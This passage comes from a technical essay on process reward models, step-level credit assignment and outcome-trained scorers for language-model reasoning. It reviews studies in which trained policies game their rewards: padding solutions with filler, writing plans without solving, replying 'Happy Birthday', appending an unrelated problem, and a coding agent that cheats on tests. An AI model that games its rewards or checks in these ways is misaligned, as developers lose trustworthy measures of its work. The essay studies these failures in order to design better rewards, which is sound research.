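The efficiency figure counts only rounds of training and excludes the compute needed for the scorer. For each base policy, the scorer's training data required 20 rollouts from each of over 300,000 prefixes, or about six million completions. The 2B model's entire reinforcement learning run used roughly 320,000 solutions. A PAV may still save compute overall if a developer uses it for many runs, but the saving on a single run is much less clear.

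PAVs also improved exploration. A PAV can reward a promising opening even when the policy can't yet turn it into a correct solution. After training with PAVs, the 2B model was more likely to find a right answer within any number of attempts up to 128. It also solved many problems that it had failed with 256 attempts before reinforcement learning. The policy learned solutions that outcome-only training had missed, even though the judge was the same.

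### Step rewards from log-probabilities

It is also possible to get step rewards without rollouts or a separate step scorer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train an ORM that is itself a language model, $\pi_\theta$, and compare it with a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They define the reward for a complete response $y$ as

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

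where $\beta$ is a positive constant. Training raises this reward for responses that the judge accepted and lowers it for those it rejected. Since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its steps, the logarithm splits into a sum:

$$r(y) = \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Each term serves as the reward for one step. Yuan and colleagues call the resulting scorer an implicit PRM.

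To see what these terms measure, let $q(s)$ be the sum of the terms up to prefix $s$, so that $q(s) = \beta\log\left[\pi_\theta(s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\right]$. Now average $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over every continuation $c$ that the reference model could write:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid s\right] = \sum_c \pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid s)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(s)\,\pi_\theta(c \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid s)} = \frac{\pi_\theta(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}$$

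The reference probabilities of each continuation cancel, and the probabilities under $\pi_\theta$ add up to 1. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

$$q(s) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid s\right]$$

$q(s)$ summarises the rewards that would follow if the reference model finished the work from $s$. The reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is $q(s') - q(s)$, which is much like an advantage.

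The score $q$ is an exponential average of the outcome reward, which gives more weight to high rewards than an ordinary average does, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as an exact expectation. If two continuations are equally likely and have rewards of 0 and 1, their ordinary average is 0.50. The exponential average is 0.62 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.97 with $\beta = 0.05$, the setting in the experiments. Yuan and colleagues also prove that $q$ lies between the ordinary average and the highest reachable reward.

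The derivation works for any two language models, including untrained ones, so it can't show that the step rewards are accurate. It guarantees only that they are consistent with the rewards for complete responses, which are learned from the judge's labels. The step rewards in a response add up to the ORM's score for that response.

Yuan and colleagues trained implicit PRMs on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, then used them to choose among up to 64 solutions from each of three language models. The best version was trained with DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Its choices were right 50.4% of the time on average, compared with 47.8% for a scorer trained with the Math-Shepherd method on rollout labels from the same data. A version that didn't need pairs reached 48.4%, and Math-Shepherd used almost 39 times as much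 compute as that version.

More than half of the improvement came from what an ordinary Llama model had already learned, rather than from the outcome labels. A single solution from the three models was right 39.1% of the time on average. Choosing the solution to which the Llama model gave the highest probability, without any of this training, raised the figure to 45.8%.

Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no gain. The step labels may have only repeated what the model had already learned from the outcome labels, since both came from the same kind of answer check. Yuan and colleagues caution that noise in the step labels or the training method they chose could also explain the result. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes several later methods that don't need step labels supplied to them, including one that derives temporary step labels from whether the final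 answer is correct.

### What better credit buys

Suppose a coding agent takes 60 steps and passes the tests, and only the fifth step affects whether it passes, because the agent begins to cheat there. Cheats are still rare, so the average score is about 0.60. Outcome-only training with that average as its baseline gives each of the 60 steps a credit of +0.40. Exact advantages give the fifth step +0.35 and the others zero.

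The average push on the fifth step is the same in both cases, because 5% of cheating runs fail and get −0.60. The other 59 steps get undeserved credit, which cancels out only over many runs, as the agent tries alternatives at those steps and these pass equally often. With more accurate credit, the developer needs fewer runs, whether the tests favour honest repairs or cheats.

Better exploration can also help a policy find either correct solutions or exploits. Rewarding promising first steps before the policy could complete a solution helped Gemma solve problems it previously couldn't. On tasks with a flawed test suite, the same kind of reward could favour the first steps of an exploit that the prover can complete but the policy can't yet.

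## What goes wrong when predicted success is paid out as reward

Advantages and shaping rewards both depend on how much a step changes the predicted chance of success. A developer could instead use the predicted chance itself as the reward for each step and let the training algorithm add up the rewards. The highest totals then tend to go to work with many steps rather than to the most promising work.

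### Adding up exact values

The success rates after each step of the three-step solution in the first section were 0.75, 0.25 and 1.00, which sum to 2.0 if used as rewards. Suppose the policy adds a line after step 1 that only restates the problem. The chance of success stays at 0.75, so the line earns another 0.75 and raises the total to 2.75. Ten such lines would add 7.5. An advantage or a shaping reward would give each line nothing, because the chance of success doesn't change.

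Filler can also lift a wrong solution above a right one. If a second solution shares the first two steps but fails at the third, its scores sum to 1.0. With the judge's final score included, the right solution gets 3.0 and the wrong one still gets 1.0. Adding three lines of filler after step 1 raises the wrong one's total to 3.25.

All the scores in this example are exact, so a more accurate scorer wouldn't help. The value of a prefix equals the average of the values one step further on, which means that every score along the way has the same expected value as the problem itself. If a policy always writes $T$ steps and receives its own exact values as rewards, its expected total is

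$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} V^\pi(s_t)\right] = T\,V^\pi(s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the problem. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time in ten steps gets 9 on average, while one that succeeds 50% of the time in twenty steps gets 10. Adding the final score changes these to 9.9 and 10.5, so the worse policy still comes out ahead. Filler stops paying only near the length limit, where it leaves too little room to finish and the value drops.

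A stronger completer doesn't help either. Setlur and colleagues point out that it can succeed from almost any prefix, so its action-values give undeserved bonuses to trivial steps such as restating the question.

### Empty steps in training

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried this with real models in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, and tested it on MATH. They also trained a PRM and an ORM. The PRM learned from Math-Shepherd's hard labels, for which a 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight completions of each prefix. They added each scorer's output to the success reward, which the model got for a correct final answer.

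Before training, the model solved 24.90% of the test problems with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Training with the success reward alone raised this to 30.58%. Adding the ORM gave 30.57%, and Gao and colleagues suggest that it didn't help because training already had access to the true result. Adding the PRM's step scores gave 11.16% after one pass through the training data, less than half the accuracy before training, and accuracy fell further with later passes.

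What the model learned to write explains the drop. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. Later steps were just single words and an emoji. The total reward was 146.42. A right answer earned 5 and each step at most 1, so the model must have written at least 140 steps.

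The high scores at the start may well have been accurate. A hard label records whether at least one of eight completions succeeds. If the completer solves a problem 30% of the time, a line that does nothing gets a label of 1 with probability $1-0.7^8$, or about 94%. The PRM rated the emoji and the single words as poor, with scores of only 0.12 to 0.20. But a low score is still a positive reward, and the model could collect it any number of times.

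*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) also reports that with two kinds of step scorer, rewards rose quickly while the text became repetitive and accuracy fell. The paper's own scorer, which ties each step's reward closely to the final outcome, did better.

Agents can similarly overdo useful steps. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), step rewards encouraged a video-editing agent to inspect footage and reflect on its work. After 30 updates, the step rewards continued to rise but the outcome reward fell, because the agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. To counter this, the researchers lowered the weight of the step rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30. That agent averaged 0.568 across three types of task, barely more than an agent trained on outcomes alone, which averaged 0.559.

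### Averages, penalties and clipping

When long solutions earn too much reward, the natural remedy is to correct for length. Gao and colleagues tested several corrections on a short solution to a word problem about baseball cards. They padded it with filler lines such as "Step done", with copies of a middle step, or with copies of the last sentence. With raw scores, filler lines and copied steps raised the total reward enormously. A penalty for each step didn't reliably prevent this. Dividing by the number of steps worked better, but the solution still scored higher than the original when padded with enough copies of the last sentence.

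Averaging the scores doesn't prevent padding, because any filler that scores above the current average raises it. The three-step solution's scores average 0.67, and adding ten copies of its last line, each with a score of 1.00, raises the average to 0.92.

Gao and colleagues also tried normalising the step scores before training on them. Accuracy was 29.66% after the second pass through the data but 12.36% after the fifth, so normalisation delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

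Their first remedy of their own, Clip, makes every step reward zero or negative. If $p_k$ is the score of the prefix ending with step $k$, and $\eta$ is a threshold that the developer chooses, the reward for the step is

$$\min(p_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

With $\eta = 0.7$, the steps of the three-step solution get rewards of 0, −0.45 and 0. Filler gets 0 after step 1 and −0.45 after step 2, so adding it never increases the total reward.

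But the penalties don't cancel, so Clip can also change which policy is best, this time in favour of short solutions. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem 30% of the time and the scorer gives exact values. The average value of its prefixes is then 0.3, and the average penalty per step is at least 0.4. With a success reward of 5, a ten-step attempt earns an average of 1.5 for success but loses at least 4 to penalties. Writing a wrong answer straight away scores better, because the only penalty is 0.7. Gao and colleagues didn't see a collapse into short answers, perhaps because hard labels are lenient and few reasonable prefixes score that low. With Clip, accuracy was 30.30%, about the same as with the success reward alone.

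### Delta and its reversed sign

Their second remedy, Delta, subtracts neighbouring scores. In a solution with $K$ steps, the reward for step $k$ is

$$d_k = \begin{cases} p_k - p_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ p_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

so the last step gets only the success reward. This resembles potential-based shaping, but the sign is the other way round. Shaping takes the score after a step and subtracts the score *before* it. Delta subtracts the score after the *next* step.

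*TACO* (2026), a method for training agents that use tools, subtracts the earlier score from the later one, as is usual. It cites the shaping theorem as support but not as a full guarantee, because its scores only approximate state values and it applies them to whole attempts under GRPO's normalisation.

For the three-step solution, the two formulas give these rewards, leaving out the judge's score:

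| | Score | Shaping reward | Shaping, this step onward | Delta reward | Delta, this step onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0.75 |
| Step 2 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.75 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Step 3 | 1.00 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| End of the solution | | −1.00 | | | |

With shaping, the rewards from any step onward sum to minus the score of the prefix *before* that step, which is only a baseline, whereas with Delta they sum to the step's own score.

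Delta's rewards also contain a minus sign for every score, but it has no effect on the step that earned the score. The deduction for step 2's score is part of the reward for step 1. Policy-gradient algorithms credit a step only with the rewards from that point on, because earlier rewards normally can't depend on it. Under Delta they do depend on it, and the algorithm ignores this. As Gao and colleagues derive, every step except the last therefore gets the credit

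$$R + \alpha\,p_k$$

where $R$ is the final score and $\alpha$ is the weight of the step scores relative to the success reward.

This prevents filler from accumulating. A line that restates the problem after step 1 gets a credit of 0.75 from its score, no matter how many copies follow, and an average next step would also get 0.75. Step 2 still gets positive credit, but well below that average, so training with a baseline discourages it.

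What Delta adds to outcome training depends on whose chances of success the scorer predicts. If the scores are the exact values of the policy in training, the expected credit is $(1+\alpha)Q^\pi$, which only multiplies the outcome-only gradient by a constant. In this experiment, the scores estimated the chances of a larger model with eight tries. Calling that prover $\mu$, the expected credit is

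$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\,Q^\mu(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\,A^\mu(s,a) + \alpha\,V^\mu(s)$$

The last term is a baseline, so the remaining terms form the effective reward that Setlur and colleagues proposed, with a best-of-8 prover. Delta therefore works as a prover bonus, although it resembles shaping.

Like the bonus, Delta can change which policy is best. In the algebra and geometry problem from the previous section, the lower-scoring geometry approach earns more reward under Delta once $\alpha$ exceeds 2/3. Gao and colleagues gave the success reward a weight of 5 and the step scores a weight of 1, so their $\alpha$ was only 0.2.

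Moving the optimum can be useful if the scores track the quality of the work better than the tests do. In the coding agent example, the knowledgeable scorer gives 0.10 to a prefix that begins the cheat and 0.60 to one that begins the honest repair. Delta's credit for the first step is $0.95 + 0.10\alpha$ for the cheat and $0.60 + 0.60\alpha$ for the repair, so training favours the repair when $\alpha$ is above 0.7. Shaping could not achieve this at any weight. But if an exact predictor of the test results replaces the knowledgeable scorer, the credits are $0.95(1+\alpha)$ and $0.60(1+\alpha)$, so the cheat always earns more.

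Delta reached 30.68% on MATH, and the combination of Clip and Delta reached 31.44%. The scorer that had reduced accuracy to 11.16% did no harm once the formula changed. The combination's lead of 0.86 points over the success reward could be due to chance on a test of this size. Results for five other Qwen models make a modest gain more plausible. With random sampling instead of greedy decoding, the combination beat the success reward on MATH for all six models, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

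### Treating means as ends

Padding is one example of the more general mistake of rewarding an agent for being in a position from which success is likely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can turn out, using an agent that operates forever and whose designer wants the highest average reward per step. There are three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$, taking the agent to an intermediate state. The intermediate state gives a reward of $-1$ per step, and the agent can stay there or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward $M$ and returns the agent to the common state.

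The best policy always moves on, for an average reward of $\epsilon(M-1)/(1+2\epsilon)$. The worst policy goes to the intermediate state and stays there, for an average of −1.

Now suppose the training reward $\hat r$ mixes some value into the true reward $r$:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V^*$$

Here $\beta$ is the degree of mixing and $V^*$ is the value under the best policy, measured relative to that policy's average reward. Adding a constant to $\hat r$ or multiplying it by a positive number makes no difference. The numbers below are for $\epsilon = 0.01$, $M = 1000$ and $\beta = 0.1$, with values counted from the common state.

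| State | True reward | Value | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 979.4 | 97.0 |
| Goal | 1000 | 990.2 | 999.0 |

The intermediate state has a high value because the goal is one move away. An agent that stays there collects 97.0 per step without ever reaching the goal. An agent that repeatedly goes to the goal averages only 10.7, because it spends nearly all its time in the common state. Maximising the training reward therefore produces the worst policy under the true reward. In this example, a $\beta$ of about 0.011 is enough to cause this.

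By the theorem, for any minimum degree of mixing $\beta_*$ above zero, the policy that maximises the training reward is the worst possible one if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. The proof uses $\epsilon < \beta_*/3$ and $M > 9/\beta_*^2$. With 10% mixing, that means an $\epsilon$ below about 0.033 and an $M$ above 900, although these conditions are stricter than necessary. If the reward is the value function alone, $M$ need only exceed $(1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)/(1-\epsilon^2)$, which is barely above 1 when $\epsilon$ is small.

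Marklund and colleagues prove this only for their three states. They expect trouble in other settings where an agent can't often visit the highly rewarding states but can easily return to a state with high value and poor reward. They also note that real reward functions are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. Written solutions differ from the example because they end, and a length limit caps how long a policy can linger. But they share both features, since a right answer is rewarded only once, while a policy can keep the predicted success of a promising prefix at 0.75 by writing more lines until it reaches the limit.

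This kind of mixing can also come from human feedback. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), describe a robot that should reach a treasure. A person comparing two short paths that both stop before the treasure will probably prefer the one that gets closer. The usual way of learning rewards from such choices assumes that people judge only the rewards within each path, so it assigns a reward to getting closer. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single moves according to where the moves lead, this method recovers the value function plus a constant. They connect this to an agent in the game *Montezuma's Revenge* that trained on a reward learned from human feedback. The agent had to climb a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

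They also consider an agent whose real goal is to shut down. If it earns some reward for each step towards shutdown, it may stay on to keep collecting that reward.

Rewarding exact advantages instead of values avoids the problem, but Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and others in which agents trained on approximate advantages did poorly.

### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

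Gao and colleagues' PRM learned from hard labels, which are lenient, so the labels could be to blame. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on much better labels from PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked each step of mathematical solutions for correctness. It beat every scorer they compared it with on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution.

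Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum of the step scores still made it collapse after 25 updates. After 80 updates, its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. It collapsed just as early when a tenth of the problems also had a reward for verified answers.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the cause with a nine-step response that contains errors. The first three steps plan the work and the other six carry it out. Their scorer gave wrong steps negative scores, so this failure didn't depend on every step getting a positive score. Each step's credit was the sum of its own score and all later scores. The credit was +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82 for the planning steps and negative for the other six, including correct ones. The whole response scored 2.54, but the planning steps alone would have scored 2.71, and the model learned to make plans without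 solving the problem.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the underlying bias as letting a few high-scoring steps compensate for wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues' alternative, PURE, lets the worst step determine the score of the whole solution. Developers often choose among finished solutions this way, and Cheng and colleagues argue that training should have the same objective. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the minimum score as its credit, and later steps get none. To do this with ordinary training code, they multiply each score $r_i$ by a weight:

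$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i$$

When the constant $\tau$ is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. With their setting of 0.1, the scores of 0.75, 0.25 and 1.00 from the three-step solution give a total of 0.254. Adding a line of filler after step 1 raises the total by only 0.003.

A version with more even weights gave every step of the nine-step response negative credit, with the most going to the first wrong step. Training with PURE stayed stable for over 200 updates. On a set of 500 MATH problems, it matched the accuracy of training on verified answers in about 30% as many updates.

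On the five benchmarks, PURE averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for verified answers alone. Adding verified answers for 10% of the problems raised PURE's average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that lead comes from AMC23, a small set of competition problems on which the combination scored 82.5% and both other methods scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the three methods' averages are within one point of each other. The result is good evidence that using the minimum prevents an early collapse, but weak evidence that step scores lead to a better final model.

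Scoring a response by its lowest step score can also be exploited. After about 270 updates, the model trained on step scores alone began answering problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A response with one harmless step has no bad step to lower its score. The scorer reads only the text up to that step, so the score can't reflect the missing solution. Cheng and colleagues saw this behavior in every run without verified answers. Training remained stable when they used verified answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems.

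In these results, adding up the step scores failed even with human labels, while taking the minimum worked much better with the same scorer. An outcome-trained scorer can therefore fail in two independent ways. It can inherit the judge's blind spots, and the developer can combine its scores badly.

### More steps, fewer steps and borrowed problems

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found similar exploits when the labels came from a language model. The model checked each solution 16 times without seeing the right answer, and a majority vote determined whether each step was labeled correct. The researchers trained a second model to write out such checks and used its judgments as rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

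In one version, 60% of the reward depended on the verdict on the whole solution and 40% on the fraction of steps that the checker marked correct. Padding a solution with extra steps can raise this fraction, although it can't exceed 1. If two of ten steps are wrong, the fraction is 0.80, and adding ten trivial correct steps raises it to 0.90. The policy learned to split simple operations into many steps. It solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and 39 later, with the same correct answer both times. This formula gave the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

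Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the policy instead learned to put its whole solution into a single step. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that other studies also report both padding and extremely short solutions, without any gain in accuracy.

The solutions are short because training subtracts a baseline from the reward for every step. Suppose the baseline is the average step reward, 0.1, and two correct solutions each have step rewards that sum to 1. After the subtraction, a ten-step solution has a total reward of 0 and a one-step solution has 0.9. Cheng and colleagues found the same bias in an early version of PURE. Their scorer treated each blank line as the end of a step, so the model stopped writing blank lines. They fixed this by computing the baseline over tokens and dividing by the maximum response length instead of the actual length.

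The most damaging exploit that Rahman and colleagues found arose without step rewards, when they rewarded only the checker's final verdict and had not yet set rules about the format of a response. The policy learned to attempt the problem and then add an unrelated one that it could solve. When asked how long a walk takes, it gave 2.5 instead of 204 minutes, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and received the full reward of 1.0. With the two checkers that judged every step before giving a verdict, training rewards reached the maximum within 50 to 100 updates, and accuracy on the real problems dropped to almost zero. The researchers prevented this by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it.

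## Whether outcome-trained scorers recognise faulty steps

If the information argument is right, an accurate scorer trained only on an answer checker's verdicts won't mark down a faulty step that doesn't change the chance of a right answer. Mathematics is a good place to test this because people can identify the wrong step in a solution, but the first such test seemed to contradict the prediction.

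### An outcome-trained scorer that agreed with people

Uesato and colleagues trained two scorers to judge each step of GSM8K solutions. They trained the first, an outcome reward model (ORM), on 96 sampled solutions per problem, labelling every step by whether the solution's final answer was right. They trained the second on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. On 913 steps from other solutions, the ORM's predictions matched the human labels 85% of the time, but matched outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time.

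Even an exact value function would show some of this gap. Suppose a solution has two sound steps followed by a slip, and its answer is wrong. The outcome label is 0 for all three steps, while the human labels are 1, 1 and 0. The value function scores the first two steps high, because nothing in them predicts the slip, and the third low. These scores match every human label but only one outcome label. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Uesato and colleagues found much the same pattern for final steps alone, where nothing remains to predict.

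The ORM also selected solutions with better reasoning. When a policy trained on human-written solutions picked its answers by majority vote, 11.4% of the right answers came with a faulty step. When the ORM chose among the policy's solutions, this fell to 4.4%, close to the 3.5% for the scorer trained on human labels. The ORM favoured sound reasoning even though the answer checker used to train it gives all right answers the same score.

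Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising sound steps was easier for the ORM than working out the answer itself. Faulty steps usually led to wrong answers in its training data, so giving them low scores was a good way to predict the checker's verdict. An exact predictor would have given full marks to every finished solution with a right answer, even if some steps were faulty. If this explanation is right, the ORM's sensitivity to bad reasoning depended on its difficulty in solving the problems, and a scorer that could solve them would rely less on the steps.

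The effect was smaller for a policy trained on final answers alone. An ORM trained on that policy's solutions reduced the share of right answers with a faulty step from 19.8% to 12.4%. The human raters disagreed too often for much confidence in the exact figures, but the smaller effect fits the information argument. A policy trained this way has learned to reach right answers through faulty steps, so the outcome labels in its data train the ORM less strongly to penalise them.

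Uesato and colleagues warn that their finding may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually makes a right answer less likely. In other domains, bad behaviour can help earn a high rating, as when an assistant nudges its users' preferences. Training can then teach a scorer to predict a higher rating when it detects such behaviour.

### Human labels for harder problems

Uesato and colleagues had also found that human step labels did little to improve final answers. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested this again in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. They paid people to mark each step of a solution to a MATH problem as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral used for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. For most solutions, labelling stopped at the first negative step. To get more out of each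 label, the researchers mainly showed people solutions that the current scorer rated highly despite their wrong answers. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested scorers by best-of-$N$ selection, which means sampling $N$ solutions to a problem, keeping the one with the highest score, and checking its answer. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with $N = 100$, the scorer trained on PRM800K chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model (ORM) and 61.3% for majority voting.

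The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using their large step scorer in place of human labellers. They trained smaller scorers on identical solutions with three kinds of label. The scorers trained on the large scorer's step labels were best at selecting solutions, followed by those trained on its single verdict per solution, and then those trained on the answer checker's verdicts.

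The experiment separates two benefits of human step labels. The large scorer can reject a right answer reached by bad reasoning, so using its verdicts instead of the checker's improves the standard for judging solutions. Using one verdict per step instead of one per solution keeps that standard and also shows where the mistake is. Both changes helped, but the researchers measured success by final answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often any of the scorers detected a faulty step.

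### A test for the first wrong step

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured directly whether outcome-trained scorers recognise faulty steps. They collected 3,400 solutions written by twelve language models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two sets of competition problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. People with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution or judged the whole solution correct. The researchers kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed. They dropped about 30% under this rule, so the benchmark probably lacks some of the hardest cases.

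A scorer must name the same step as the annotators, or pass the solution if it is sound. If $a_e$ is its accuracy on faulty solutions and $a_c$ its accuracy on sound ones, its F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

On the usual scale of 0 to 100, a scorer that passes every solution gets 0. A scorer that guesses blindly on seven-step solutions, passing about a quarter of them and naming a random step as faulty in the rest, gets about 15.

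The annotations also show that some solutions with right answers contain a faulty step. The share was 3.5% in GSM8K, 18.8% in MATH, 32.2% in OlympiadBench and 51.8% in Omni-MATH. It rises as the problems get harder, so the checker's verdict becomes a less reliable sign of sound reasoning.

### Rollouts, a model judge and people compared

In January 2025, the Qwen team at Alibaba, which had also built ProcessBench, compared three sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. The team trained three scorers from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The first was trained on 860,000 solutions with hard labels from eight rollouts per step. The second was trained on the same solutions, but a larger language model labelled each step as correct or incorrect. The third was trained on 264,000 samples from PRM800K.

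| Problem set | Right answers with a faulty step | F1 with rollout labels | F1 with model-judge labels | F1 with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 74.0 | 60.9 | 68.2 |
| MATH | 18.8% | 47.3 | 49.5 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 19.4 | 39.4 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 19.8 | 36.1 | 44.3 |
| Average | | 40.1 | 46.5 | 56.5 |

Human labels produced the best average with less than a third as much data, even though they covered only MATH problems. The comparison between rollout labels and the model judge is the best controlled, because both were applied to the same solutions.

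Rollout labels did best on GSM8K. Uesato and colleagues' finding therefore holds for the kind of problem they studied, where solutions with right answers rarely contain faulty steps, but not for competition problems, where they often do. This pattern fits the information argument, although the problems also get harder down the table and every scorer gets worse.

A scorer trained on rollout labels can reject sound solutions as well as miss errors. On OlympiadBench, the scorer trained on these labels passed only 41.3% of the entirely sound solutions, compared with 97.1% for the scorer trained on the judge's labels. This would happen if it gave low scores to sound steps on problems the policy was unlikely to solve. By contrast, a scorer that the Qwen team trained on the public Math-Shepherd data passed 93.8% of the sound solutions but located only 7.4% of the errors.

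### Why best-of-8 reversed the order

The same scorers ranked in the opposite order when the team used them to choose among eight solutions. Averaged over seven sets of problems, the choices were correct 65.9% of the time when the scorer was trained on rollout labels, 65.3% with the model judge's labels and 64.9% with human labels.

Best-of-8 selection is graded only on the final answer. Suppose only one of eight solutions to a competition problem has the right answer, and it contains a faulty step. A scorer that detects the faulty step may lose a point because it ranks that solution below one with a wrong answer and a less obvious mistake. A scorer that simply predicts the checker's verdict is more likely to pick the right answer.

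The gap of one percentage point is small, and majority voting beat all three scorers with 66.2%. The Qwen team multiplied the scores of all the steps, which may have hidden a larger gap. Multiplying makes little sense when the scores are success probabilities. The three-step solution from the first section has the right answer, but its values of 0.75, 0.25 and 1.00 multiply to 0.19. When the team used only the last score, scorers trained on rollout labels did better at selecting solutions, while those trained on human or model-judge labels did worse.

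Since many developers had tuned their scorers for best-of-$N$ selection, they may have been rewarding tolerance of bad reasoning without knowing it.

### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

The deciding cases for oversight are solutions that an answer checker accepts although their reasoning is faulty. ProcessBench has 521 of them, and the Qwen team counted how often each scorer found the faulty step:

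| Training labels | Faulty steps found, average of four sets | Faulty steps found, all cases counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd rollouts | 3.8% | 4% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 38.2% | 33% |
| Rollouts with consensus filtering | 53.9% | 56% |

The published averages give the seven GSM8K cases the same total weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. The second column corrects for this, and the order stays the same.

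This scorer passed nearly everything, so its find rate of 3.8% is worse than naming a random step each time. The scorer that Math-Shepherd's creators released did better on these cases, at 13.9%, but it also rejected sound solutions more often.

The best result in the table came from a method the team calls consensus filtering. A language model judges the steps of each solution, and the solution stays in the training data only if the model and the rollouts place the first error at the same step. Filtering halved a collection of three million samples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter scorer reached an F1 of 73.5, compared with 56.5 for the scorer trained on human labels.

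Consensus filtering works for automatic labels, but it doesn't show that outcomes alone can teach a scorer to find faulty steps that lead to right answers. Rollouts label such a step as correct. If the model judge labels it as wrong, the filter removes the solution from the data, so the scorer no longer learns to approve the step. The judge's reading of the steps therefore determines which of the rollouts' "correct" labels are used to train the scorer.

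### Low scores that arrive with the answer

The Qwen team also checked which step in each solution received the lowest score. For four publicly released scorers, including Math-Shepherd's, it was the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The team concluded that tuning for best-of-$N$ selection had made these step scorers more like ORMs.

But an exact value function would often give the final step a low score too, because the policy has some chance of recovering until it writes the wrong answer and none afterwards. The low scores may therefore come from the training target itself, with or without tuning for best-of-$N$.

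Two of the four were implicit PRMs, which learn from whole-solution labels. Their F1 scores were 31.2 and 31.3. They found about a quarter of the faulty steps in solutions with right answers, but they also flagged errors in roughly 80% of the fully correct solutions from OlympiadBench. With that many false alarms, some of the correct detections must have been luck.

An ordinary ORM with 72 billion parameters, trained to give one score to a complete solution, did better. The team cut each solution into prefixes and had the ORM score each one as if it were complete. Its F1 was 38.9, close to the 40.1 of the smaller scorer trained on 860,000 solutions with rollout labels, though the difference in size makes this a poor comparison of training methods. Still, 38.9 is far above blind guessing, so a scorer can learn something about where errors occur without any step labels.

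A scorer trained on outcomes may mostly learn whether a text is consistent with itself. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, altered the inputs to several released scorers. Deleting the question barely changed the scores, but changing its numbers or removing solution steps changed them much more. In one experiment, a small step scorer chose among 16 solutions per problem. Its choices were right 66.5% of the time with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% for the policy alone.

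The title is a little stronger than the evidence. A solution usually repeats the numbers in the question, so a reader can check much of the work without seeing the question, and the scorers responded when the question contradicted the solution. Still, the results suggest how an outcome-trained scorer could do well on GSM8K and badly on Omni-MATH. Outcome labels penalise contradictions and arithmetic slips because these tend to produce wrong answers, but a proof that leaves out a necessary case can be consistent and still end in the right answer.

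### Noise, the completer or the target

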